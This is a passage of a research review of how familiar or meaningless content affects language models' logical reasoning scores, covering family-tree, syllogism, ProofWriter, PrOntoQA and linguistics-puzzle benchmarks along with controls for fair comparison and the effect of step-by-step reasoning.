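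The faulty rules make it harder to say how much the symbols lowered scores. They appeared only in the English problems, which were the meaningful ones in the main comparison. On the one tree on which ChatGPT was tested in both formats, it scored 69.3% in English with meaningful names and 49.0% with symbols, a gap of 20 points. In logical notation, where the rules were correct, it scored 61.4% and 52.6%, a gap of 9 points. The second comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the loss of meaning accounted for less of ChatGPT's decline than the English figures imply.

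#### People's names and relation names

In another test of ChatGPT on deduction, relation names mattered more than people's names. Accuracy was 69.3% with all the original names, 63.6% when labels such as e1 replaced the people's names, and 54.5% when labels replaced the relations. Replacing both gave 57.5%, so people's names made little difference once the relations were replaced.

One possible reason is that first names reveal a person's sex. Each of the 28 relations applies to only one sex, so a reader can reject the test statement "Jonathan is aunt of Thomas" without consulting the family tree. Suppose half of the false statements had a new first person, and half of those people were of the wrong sex. A solver could then reject a quarter of the false statements on sex alone. If it accepted everything else, it would score 62.5%, not far below ChatGPT's average of 66.1% on the meaningful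 version.

#### Swapped meanings

Tang and colleagues report that models did worse on the counter-commonsense version than on the symbolic one. But GPT-4 scored higher on deduction with swapped meanings (73.4%) than with symbols (67.6%). ChatGPT did score lower with swapped meanings, but both of its scores were close to the 52.4% that random guessing achieved on this tree. On induction, GPT-4 got five rules right with swapped meanings and six with symbols, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

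GPT-4 scored about 17 points lower with the swapped words than with the ordinary ones. But if conflict with common sense were the main difficulty, symbols should have been easier than the swapped words, since they conflict with nothing. Perhaps "sister" and "nephew" are easier to keep apart than r4 and r31, even when they have the wrong meanings.

Another of their experiments suggests that symbols themselves make a task harder. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, to memorise 1,258 family facts, then trained it on changed versions of about half of them. To test each change, they ranked all the possible people by the probability the model gave them. The score was the reciprocal of the correct person's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as ½. The average score was 0.51 with ordinary relation names and 0.41 with symbols. This task required no inference, so symbolic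 problems may be hard partly because the model has to remember which label goes with what.

### Facts that nobody knows in advance

ProofWriter's problems are a useful contrast because their facts are arbitrary. Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a statement was true or false, with the nouns and adjectives either kept or replaced with labels. The columns give the number of reasoning steps.

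| | 1 step (%) | 2 steps (%) | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, direct answer | 69.0 | 63.5 | 60.3 | 51.4 |
| Labels, direct answer | 69.1 | 62.3 | 59.4 | 52.8 |
| Words, step by step | 51.5 | 45.8 | 40.3 | 30.9 |
| Labels, step by step | 56.2 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 38.6 |

When ChatGPT answered directly, the choice of labels changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points at every length. This is good evidence that unfamiliar labels alone did not cause the losses on family relations, but it is not conclusive, because the problems in this test kept their English verbs and were shorter than the family trees, which had 28 rules.

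When ChatGPT reasoned step by step, it did worse on both versions and scored 4 to 8 points lower with words than with labels. Many of the scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Tang and colleagues explain that ChatGPT more often answered that the matter could not be determined, which was always wrong because they had removed the problems with that answer. They suggest that thinking through odd statements such as "The squirrel needs the dog" made the distraction worse. If so, familiar words can hinder reasoning even when they do not suggest a particular wrong answer.

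### True, false and fictional worlds

A family tree with symbols differs from the original in several ways at once, but Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, kept the structure and wording of their problems constant while varying how the content related to the real world. For each problem in their benchmark, PrOntoQA, a program creates a chain of three to ten categories, gives some of them properties, and places an individual in one. The model then has to judge whether a statement about the individual is true. Every proof repeats one kind of step: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore.

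The program can set this problem in three kinds of world. The true-world example below follows one by Saparov and He, and the other two follow examples in *How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of how models carry out chain-of-thought reasoning internally.

| World | Facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True | Cats are carnivores; carnivores are not herbivorous; Fae is a cat. | Fae is not herbivorous. |
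| False | Vertebrates are carnivores; carnivores are spicy; Rex is a vertebrate. | Rex is spicy. |
| Fictional | Lempuses are tumpuses; tumpuses are bright; Max is a lempus. | Max is bright. |

For the true world, the program picks one of three category systems that Saparov and He wrote by hand. For the false world, it arranges real words at random, which usually produces false statements such as "All mammals are cats". The fictional world uses invented words. They also varied the number of steps (one, three or five) and whether the facts appeared in the order the proof needs them or in reverse. Extra sentences kept models from guessing the answer without following the chain.

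They tested several versions of GPT-3 with eight solved examples in each prompt. Each condition had 400 problems, so the margin of error was at most about 5 points. Only the largest and most recent version, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It was much more accurate in the true world than in the fictional and false worlds. Its accuracy was about the same in those two, though slightly lower in the false one. In the true world, its accuracy stayed the same when the proofs grew from three steps to five. In the other two, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about chance when the facts came in reverse order.

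False beliefs could still be harmful even though scores differ little between the false and fictional worlds, because in many false-world problems belief does not favour a wrong answer. For example, the premise that all vertebrates are carnivores is false, but common knowledge gives no reason to think that Rex is or isn't spicy. Belief conflicts with logic much less directly in these problems than in the conflicting syllogisms.

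Saparov and He used sentences with a simple grammar, so a program could check every step of the model's written reasoning. In the five-step fictional problems, 93.2% of the steps were valid under the rule used in the examples, and only 5.9% were invalid. The model's main difficulty was choosing between valid steps. For instance, it could follow "Fae is a carnivore" with "Fae is not herbivorous", which answers the question, or with "Fae is a mammal", which does not. Most failed proofs first went wrong at a valid step that did not lead toward the answer, and the longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return.

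This happened much less often in the true world. Familiar facts about animals helped the model choose the right path and let it skip steps, such as deriving that cats are mammals. A lower score on neutral items therefore doesn't prove that a model was only recalling answers to the familiar ones. It may have been reasoning in both cases, but choosing its next step more easily when the subject was familiar.

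### Why the direction of the change varies

In these experiments, the effect of familiar words depended on what a model could get from them. On the family trees, the words supplied the definitions, and in PrOntoQA's true world they supplied both conclusions and guidance. Scores on both were much lower without them. In ProofWriter, the words supplied almost nothing, and direct answers were just as accurate when labels replaced them.

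The evidence that familiar words lower scores when knowledge conflicts with the premises is weaker. ChatGPT did poorly on the bAbI problems, but that comparison is badly matched. Accuracy with familiar words was only slightly lower in ChatGPT's step-by-step answers on ProofWriter and in PrOntoQA's false world. GPT-4's results with swapped family words even suggest that a misleading word can be easier to work with than a symbol. Syllogisms provide better evidence of harm because they let researchers set belief directly against logic.

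The overall change in a benchmark score also depends on how often knowledge supports the correct answer. Suppose that familiar words raise the score by 30 points on items where knowledge supports the correct answer and lower it by 30 points on items where knowledge supports a wrong one. If 70% of the items are of the first kind and 30% are of the second, familiar words will raise the overall score by 12 points. If the proportions are reversed, they will lower it by 12. Researchers can allow for this by sorting the familiar items into these two groups and comparing each group with its own neutral versions.

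Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT faced the same kinds of deduction problem, so the mix of items cannot explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. The models seem to have used the same knowledge about animals differently. Text-davinci-003 tended to answer from that knowledge, while ChatGPT may have avoided doing so because the passage did not confirm it.

### The same tasks on later models

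Xu and colleagues later added four newer models to their study, but tested them only on the ordinary datasets. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the familiar deduction problems and 91% of the familiar induction problems, but only 35% of the abduction problems. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used NeuLR again, along with bAbI and PrOntoQA. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model and one of the strongest models tested, scored 99.3% on the familiar deduction problems and 99.9% on NeuLR's neutral ones. It also scored 99.6% on PrOntoQA, but only 85.5% on bAbI's induction task.

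By 2025, these deduction tests had become too easy to reveal whether content still influenced a model's plain-text answers. But when QwQ-32B had to solve the problems by writing a Python program, it got 92.8% correct with familiar words and 97.3% with random strings. This gap may come from singular and plural spellings rather than beliefs about animals. NeuLR uses one string for both "wolf" and "wolves", whereas a program that compares the original words letter by letter will treat them as two different species.

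## What random strings change besides meaning

When a model scores lower after random strings replace the familiar words in a benchmark, researchers usually argue like this:

1. A reasoner who goes by logical form scores the same whatever the subject words are.
2. Random strings remove the meaning of those words and change nothing else.
3. The model scored lower with random strings.
4. Therefore the model relies on meaning.

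Statements 1 and 3 already imply that the model doesn't rely purely on form. Concluding that the drop came from the loss of meaning also requires statement 2. Statement 3 is a matter of measurement, since the drop has to exceed chance and the items have to match their originals. Statements 1 and 2 are more doubtful, because strings such as SPq7RwK2 differ from words in more than meaning, and a capable reasoner can make more mistakes on unfamiliar material.

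### Longer problems with similar labels

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens for a language model. Its tokens are mainly character sequences that occur often, so even an ordinary word may need several. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, give the example of "linguistics", which OpenAI's tokeniser o200k_base cuts into "ling", "u" and "istics".

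Random strings break into many more tokens. Before assigning tokens, o200k_base separates letters from digits and starts a new piece wherever a capital follows a small letter, so it cuts SPq7RwK2 into at least five pieces: SPq, 7, Rw, K and 2. "Sheep are afraid of wolves." has six tokens, counting the full stop, if each word is a single token. "SPq7RwK2 are afraid of SPm4TzB9." has at least 14. The whole problem about Jessica the sheep, with its eight facts and a question, grows from about 50 tokens to at least 118.

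The strings are also hard to tell apart. All four species in that problem begin with SP, so a model has to use the later characters to match them across lines, and it has to write out the answer exactly. If a model miscopies 1% of tokens, it will get a one-token answer wrong 1% of the time and a five-token answer wrong about 5% of the time, even when it has worked out the right answer.

Xiong and colleagues tested how well models handle the letters inside words. Google's Gemma2-9B spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly, but it often reported letters that a word did not contain. When GPT-4o was asked to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", it wrote "intellaigenca" instead of "intealligeancea". Xiong and colleagues also say that models tend to revert to common spellings, which could change a string that resembles a word. However, a logic problem only requires a model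 to copy strings, which is easier than editing them. These results suggest a possible source of error but don't show how often it affects reasoning tests.

A string that resembles a word may also not be neutral for the model. Tang and colleagues replaced the names of family relations with random letters. ChatGPT interpreted "ntoea", which stood for "female", as "not outgoing", and "yufevh", which stood for "parent of", as friendship. From the rule that defines a mother, it concluded that Emily was jealous of Nico. Its answer was still correct because it had applied the rule properly to its invented meanings. In another test, where "icers" stood for "uncle of", it rejected the true statement that Jonathan is David's uncle, and its output gave the reason that David was not an ice skater.

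### Comparing three kinds of label

If tokenisation were the main difficulty, single-token labels should help. Tang and colleagues tested this on one family tree by comparing numbered labels such as r1, random sequences of four to eight letters, and meaningless single-token symbols such as "atis". The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy on deduction with four kinds of prompt.

| | Numbered labels (%) | Random letters (%) | Single-token symbols (%) |
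|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Step by step | 57.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Solved examples | 57.2 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| Step by step, with examples | 52.3 | 52.9 | 52.3 |

When ChatGPT answered directly, it was at or near chance with every kind of label, since random guessing scored 52.4% on what appears to be the same tree. The test was therefore too hard to show which label does the most harm, although Tang and colleagues concluded that numbered labels work best.

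The 2-point gap in the first row is also no larger than other variation in the study. Three wordings of the prompt gave 51.5%, 53.8% and 54.5%, and Tang and colleagues kept the best one. Across the ten family trees, scores for direct answers with numbered labels ranged from 49.5% to 56.6%. With about 600 statements per tree, each tree's score has a standard error of about 2 points.

For the same reasons, the results don't show that tokenisation is harmless. Single-token symbols did no better than random letters, but they had their own drawback, because ChatGPT often mistook them for words or typing errors.

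### Random names in reading comprehension

In an older study, *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of lost knowledge and unfamiliar names more successfully. They used questions whose answer is a name in an accompanying passage, and replaced that name everywhere it appeared with a name from another answer in the same test, a real name from a database, or a random string of the same length. They repeated each kind of replacement with five random draws and averaged the scores.

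The models tested were BERT and two of its successors, which are far smaller than current chatbots and needed separate training for each dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key exactly.

| | Original name | Name from another answer | Database name | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| BERT on TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |
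| RoBERTa on TriviaQA | 78.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 35.6 |
| SpanBERT on TriviaQA | 79.1 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 51.9 |

Replacing a name with one from another answer prevents the model from using facts it learned about the original person or place, but the new name is still familiar. On TriviaQA, this change lowered BERT's score by 14 points. Using a random string instead lowered it by another 34 points, so most of the total loss came from something other than missing facts about the original name.

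RoBERTa and SpanBERT both lost about 11 points when one familiar name replaced another, which suggests that they relied on knowledge to a similar extent. Using random strings instead lowered RoBERTa's score by another 32 points but SpanBERT's by only 16. Comparing only the scores for original names and random strings would therefore wrongly suggest that RoBERTa relied much more on knowledge. Yan and colleagues attribute SpanBERT's advantage to its training to fill in whole phrases.

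People marked the answers in SQuAD's passages, whereas TriviaQA's questions were automatically paired with documents that contain the answer, whether or not those documents support it. A model trained on TriviaQA may therefore learn to pick a plausible-looking name, and a random string doesn't look like one. Yan and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a separate program to recognise names in SQuAD's passages. It recognised 84.4% of the original place names but only 27.6% of the random strings that replaced them.

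Even real names can be unfamiliar to a model. On SearchQA, a dataset built much like TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6% when the replacements were American names and 46.2% when they were Chinese names in Roman letters.

### Linguistics puzzles with altered spelling

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, changes the spelling of whole languages. It adapts 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the student has to work out the rules and translate new examples. A model that already knows the language can answer without this reasoning.

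Replacing whole words with random strings would make these problems unsolvable, because the language rules they test concern parts of words. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after "e" or "i" and *-suz* after "o" or "u". A new spelling can replace one pair of vowels with another but must keep each pair together. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate respelling rules for each problem and used them to generate up to six new spellings.

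The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but with altered spelling the highest score was GPT-5's 48%. Part of this drop probably reflects lost knowledge. The drop was much larger for some widely spoken languages, reaching 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one, whereas some new spellings of a Navajo problem raised scores. Strange spelling alone should not lower scores so much more in Italian than in Navajo. Scores also fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole drop.

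Khouja and colleagues tested whether tokenisation was responsible by giving the problems to Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, with the words split in three different ways.

| | Usual tokens (%) | Dash between letters (%) | One token per letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 8.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Altered spelling | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Khouja and colleagues point out that splitting words into letters did not improve scores on the altered problems, so awkward tokens probably did not make those problems hard. But splitting the original words lowered the score to about the level of the altered problems, and the gap between the two spellings shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single letters. Much of the original spelling's advantage therefore depended on its usual tokens. The model may need those tokens to recognise words it knows, in which case the effects of knowledge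 and tokenisation overlap. One model with scores below 9% is too little evidence to decide between these interpretations.

### Ability and performance

A reasoner who goes by form will score the same under any renaming only if they never make mistakes. People do worse on the abstract version of Wason's card puzzle than on the drinking rule, but some can solve both. Competence is what someone is able to do, and performance is what they manage on a particular occasion, so a drop in performance does not prove a lack of competence.

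Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the altered problems for Khouja and colleagues and confirmed that the same steps still solved them. But both found the new versions disorienting because they knew the original spelling.

Group averages can hide individual competence too. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven valid argument forms into longer proofs and fills them with randomly chosen sentences, such as "doors are solids". Readers must say whether a final statement is true, false or uncertain, given the premises. The 18 human participants averaged 73%, but four of them answered all seven of their questions correctly. Although seven questions are too few to measure anyone's ability precisely, at least these four coped well with premises that made little sense together.

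A slightly higher error rate at each step can also produce a large drop in the final score. Suppose a proof has five steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A reasoner who gets 99% of steps right will solve about 95% of the proofs. If random strings lower that rate to 95%, the reasoner will solve only about 77%, a drop of 18 points, even though it uses the same method in both versions. A fall to chance is more serious, because the score then gives no evidence that the model can do the task at all.

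This defence is about what a model can do, not how reliable it is. If a model makes many more mistakes on unfamiliar material, people who use it on such material have a problem whether or not the defence is right.

### Why a steady score is not proof either

An unchanged score suggests that the model did not need the words the researcher replaced. It does not show that the model relies on logical form, because a shallow rule can work just as well with random strings.

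A model can solve the inductive problems in Xu and colleagues' NeuLR benchmark by copying a property from another member of the same species, without forming a general rule. A researcher could tell the two methods apart by describing nine black crows and then a white one, and asking for the colour of an eleventh. Copying the most recent example would give "white", while going by the majority would give "black".

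JustLogic contains a more damaging shortcut. The final statement repeats or negates something in the premises when the correct answer is "true" or "false", but not when it is "uncertain". A program can therefore answer "uncertain" whenever the statement doesn't appear in the premises, and otherwise look for negative wording to choose between "true" and "false". Chen and colleagues found that this rule, using the generator's record of which sentences matched, scored 79.6% without any reasoning, higher than seven of the ten models they tested. It scored 71.8% when it compared only the visible text.

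Random strings would not remove this shortcut, since a repeated sentence would still be repeated. Chen and colleagues estimated the shortcut's influence by looking only at questions it got wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% on these questions, compared with 88.8% overall, and Llama3-70B scored 49.1%, compared with 64.6% overall. People scored 77.8% on them, above their overall average, so the questions were not simply harder. The weaker models may have used something like the shortcut, but people apparently did not.

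The rest of a sentence can also restore the meaning that a random string was meant to remove. In "Mipple poured the dorb into a tarvel and drank it", a dorb is a drink and a tarvel is some kind of container. One of Tang and colleagues' problems from ProofWriter contains the sentence "The e30 eats the e27", so a reader can guess that e30 is an animal and e27 is food. A steady score on such problems could mean that the model ignores meaning, or that it works out enough meaning from the grammar and verbs.

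### Controls for a fair comparison

A researcher can test these explanations by adding further versions of the same problems.

Using several kinds of replacement helps separate the effects of meaning and spelling. If numbered labels, nonce words and random strings all lower the score by about the same amount, lost meaning is the most likely cause, because it is the main change they share. If only random strings lower it, their length or appearance is probably the cause. The items must be easy enough for scores to stay well above chance. *SynthWorlds* applies the same idea to whole collections of documents. It has two versions with identical connections between things, but real-world knowledge helps in only one.

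To test the effect of length, a researcher can use familiar names that take up as many tokens as the random strings. "Icelandic sheepdogs are afraid of Mackenzie Valley wolves" is much longer than the sentence about sheep but still has a familiar meaning. Length can account for the drop in score if the score falls as far with these names as with random strings, but not if it stays high. Chen and colleagues used a related control. Adding "and" to their arguments made the premises longer, so they padded the original problems to the same length with irrelevant premises and tested six models on 350 matched problems. The padding changed average accuracy by only 0.3 points, but long names could still have a larger effect.

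A question about a single stated fact tests whether a model can keep track of the labels. In the problem about Jessica, a researcher could ask what species NPz5MgV7 is, which line 8 states directly. If the model fails, its wrong answers to the full problem are little evidence about its logic. If it succeeds, the researcher can estimate how much of the drop comes from losing track of labels. Suppose the model finds a stated fact 99% of the time with words and 95% of the time with strings. It should score about 98% and 90% on a problem that needs two such facts, so only a drop of more than 8 points would need a further explanation.

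Removing the premises shows how much a model can answer from the question alone. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on five benchmarks:

| | Accuracy without premises (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.1 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| ProofWriter | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| CLUTRR | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| JustLogic | 33.7 | 33.3 |

Accuracy above chance means that knowledge or a clue in the question helps. LogiQA 2.0, a set of exam questions written by people, clearly fails this test. Accuracy near chance is harder to interpret, because knowledge may help on some questions and mislead on others. For example, a JustLogic problem can end with the statement "doors are solids" and have "false" as its correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have answered entirely from its beliefs and still scored close to chance.

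Testing a model without the premises can also miss clues that the model doesn't use. A simple rule based only on the wording of JustLogic's final statements scored 66.4%, twice what GPT-4 scored without the premises. "True" and "false" statements nearly always start with a phrase such as "It is not true that", but most "uncertain" ones do not. A stricter test would be to train a simple program on the questions alone and check whether it beats chance.

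A variation is to remove one piece of information at a time. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with linguistics puzzles, deleting individual examples and recording which questions depend on them. A model that reasons from the examples should start to fail on the questions that need a deleted example and do as well as before on the rest. If it still answers the affected questions correctly, it must have another source for those answers.

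Testing with several random draws shows whether a result depends on particular strings. If accuracy varies widely between draws, some strings may resemble words or be unusually easy to confuse, and the average is more informative than any single score. Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst result across the different spellings, which reduced GPT-5's score from 48% to 29%. Some of that reduction would occur by chance even if spelling made no difference. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would get all of six attempts right less than 2% of the time. A fair comparison would also take the worst of several runs with the same spelling.

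A human baseline measures how much harder the new versions are for people who had no relevant knowledge to lose. Khouja and colleagues gave six of their easier problems to 172 adults who spoke only English. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the altered spelling. After adjusting for differences between problems, the drop was 5.8 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The paper gives the models' average drop on these problems as 8.6 points in one place and 12.8 in another. It also reports that reasoning models lost about as much as people did.

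A drop of about 6 points on these problems is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on knowledge of the language, while a drop of 13 points would be harder to explain by strange spelling alone. The human figure is uncertain because only half of the participants did better than random guessing. Participants given the altered spelling also tended to spend less time on the problem, so some of their drop may have come from giving up sooner.

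## Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the effect

Many of the models in the earlier experiments had to answer immediately. Current models usually write a chain of thought first, and companies train reasoning models to write long ones. If content misleads models mainly when they answer without writing out steps first, step-by-step reasoning should reduce the effect.

### How steps could help or harm

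The argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. A model that may reply with only one word has to judge the argument from that wording. A model that can write first might call mammals M, things that walk W and whales H, which turns the argument into "All M are W; all H are M; so all H are W", a standard valid form. A language model bases each new word on all the text before it, including its own output, so its later steps can build on the letters instead of the original wording.

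But a model can also write steps that lead to the conclusion it already finds believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The premises are that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion is that no birds are cows. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The same form of argument would lead from "all dogs are mammals" and "some mammals are not pets" to the false conclusion that no pets are dogs. The model nevertheless called the argument about cows valid, and its explanation included the claim that "a bird is not a mammal". That claim would make the argument valid if it were a premise, but the model had added it from its knowledge of animals.

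### The same models with and without steps

The most direct test gives the same models the same problems with and without step-by-step reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) did this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, using ten openly available models and 384 syllogisms that covered all 64 pairs of premises. One prompt allowed only the reply "valid" or "invalid", and the other asked the model to think step by step before answering. The content effect in the table is accuracy on supporting items minus accuracy on conflicting items.

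| Model | Effect without steps (points) | Effect with steps (points) | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.1 | 7.2 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 0.3 | 80.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 1.4 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
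| Gemma 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.4 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.9 | −0.6 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.2 | 2.1 | 87.3 | 97.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average effect from 23 points to 5. In five of the models, the effect fell to within about 2 points of zero, a difference that chance alone could produce with this many items.

The content effect shrinks partly because fewer mistakes leave less room for it. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's mistakes, but those that remained still followed belief. With it, the model got 10% of the conflicting items wrong and 0.7% of the supporting ones. Qwen3-14B made too few mistakes with step-by-step reasoning to show any pattern.

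The instruction to think step by step does not reduce the content effect if the model answers directly anyway. Qwen2.5-7B mostly did this under two other wordings of the instruction, and its content effect averaged about 27 points instead of 15.

Qwen3-32B is the exception in the table. With step-by-step reasoning, it accepted 99% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 87% of those with unbelievable ones. The researchers had asked all the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking short to save computing time, and longer reasoning might have helped. *DERELAB* (2026) offers some support for this. It tests whether models revise a conclusion when new information undermines it, as when someone learns that the bird they assumed could fly is a penguin. Models showed a significant bias towards their earlier conclusions in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but extended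 thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. The parallel is loose, because keeping an earlier conclusion is a different error from accepting a believable one.

#### Steps compared with letters

Maraia and colleagues' figures show that chain of thought usually helped, although they present it as a failure. They multiplied accuracy by one minus the content effect, so a model scores 100 only if it makes no mistakes. The table shows this score for three small models. The last column gives their scores when letters replaced the subject words and the models answered without writing steps.

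| Model | Words, no steps | Words, with steps | Letters, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 85.0 |

In the study by Maraia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B did much better with chain of thought than when it answered at once. Chain of thought looks like a failure there because the study compared it with further training and with a method that changes the model's internal activity, both of which raised most scores above 88. The results of Bertolazzi and colleagues agree for this model, since their figures would give it a score of about 44 without chain of thought and 76 with it.

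Mistral 7B gained only 4 points from reasoning step by step. It correctly judged most of the same forms when they contained letters instead of words, so its main difficulty was identifying the form from the words. The prompt included instructions to analyse each premise, ignore plausibility and finish within a few sentences, but no instruction to substitute letters. Step-by-step reasoning also helped less in other languages. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55 with or without it.

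Using a fixed format for the steps does not guarantee improvement. Li and colleagues list structured chain of thought among the methods that did not work for their SemEval entry. Translating an argument into logical notation may also help little if the familiar words stay in it, as happened with Qwen3 4B in Charles University's SemEval entry.

### Fourteen models and 40 syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues compared a wider range of models, including several commercial ones. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three further versions of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They tested each model on all 160 problems, using four prompts and three settings for how randomly it chose its words, and collected 26,880 judgements across all the models.

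On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its logical validity than when the two conflicted. The effect was below 2 points for the four most accurate models and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. But these figures come from counting every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, so they mix belief bias with a tendency to answer "invalid".

The published precision and recall make it possible to estimate how much this matters, because they show how often each model accepted valid arguments and how often it accepted invalid ones. The third column below gives the effect these two rates would produce if content made no difference.

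| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported effect (points) | Effect expected without belief (points) | Same answer to normal and nonsense versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 1.4 | 1 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 96.0 | 7.5 | 1 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 7.9 | 4 | 92.1 |
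| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 12.5 | 2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4 | −7.9 | −10 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 28.0 | 30 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 31.6 | 23 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | −13.7 | −25 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 12.9 | 14 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 46.9 | 43 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9 | 20.8 | 10 | 76.7 |

About 7 of the average 10.8 points would arise without any belief bias, as would nearly all of the effect in Llama 3.2 3B, the supposed extreme case. Belief is a more likely cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where the reported effect is 10 points larger than expected, and in Gemma 3 27B, even though its reported effect is negative. The differences between the two columns probably understate the influence of belief on meaningful items, because half of the problems are nonsense, which belief can't influence.

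For the nonsense versions, the study reports how often a model's answers agreed across versions, but not its accuracy on each. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only 52% of the time. For the most accurate models, high agreement means that changing the words rarely mattered, since they could not have been right so often otherwise.

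The study provides less evidence on whether writing out steps helps. One of its prompts told the model to think step by step but also required a reply of exactly one word, so an ordinary model could not write out any steps. With this prompt, 374 wrong answers became right and 389 right answers became wrong, a difference well within chance.

Some of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before they reply, whatever the prompt. In the study's one close comparison, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary version. It accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. The cause may be technical. The majority vote treated ties as "invalid", so if the model ran out of space before giving its answer, the scoring could have counted the missing answers as rejections.

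### Sums in misleading words

A test of addition provides more direct evidence against reasoning models. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigned a new symbol to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, followed by a sum written in those symbols. In one problem, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so the sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, or the same number in the new symbols.

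The test used five sums, each with five kinds of symbol, and each model was given every problem ten times. The table shows the percentage of sums answered correctly. Two of the four models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words forming a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
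| Words requesting a longer answer | 60 | 94 | 100 | 60 |
| Words requesting a one-word answer | 40 | 88 | 94 | 40 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 96% to 40% as the symbols became more misleading. When it failed, it usually still tried to do the sum but got it wrong. Only the two reasoning models ever answered the question in the sentence instead, for instance with the name of a city. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the misleading words in a chain of thought may strengthen their influence.

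The results do not show that reasoning training makes models more vulnerable in general. The reasoning model o1 did best and answered the sentence in only 3 of its 250 trials. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did as badly as DeepSeek-R1, though their published scores are identical in four of the five rows, so one set may be a copying error. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote out steps in its answers, which makes its contrast with DeepSeek-R1 less clear.

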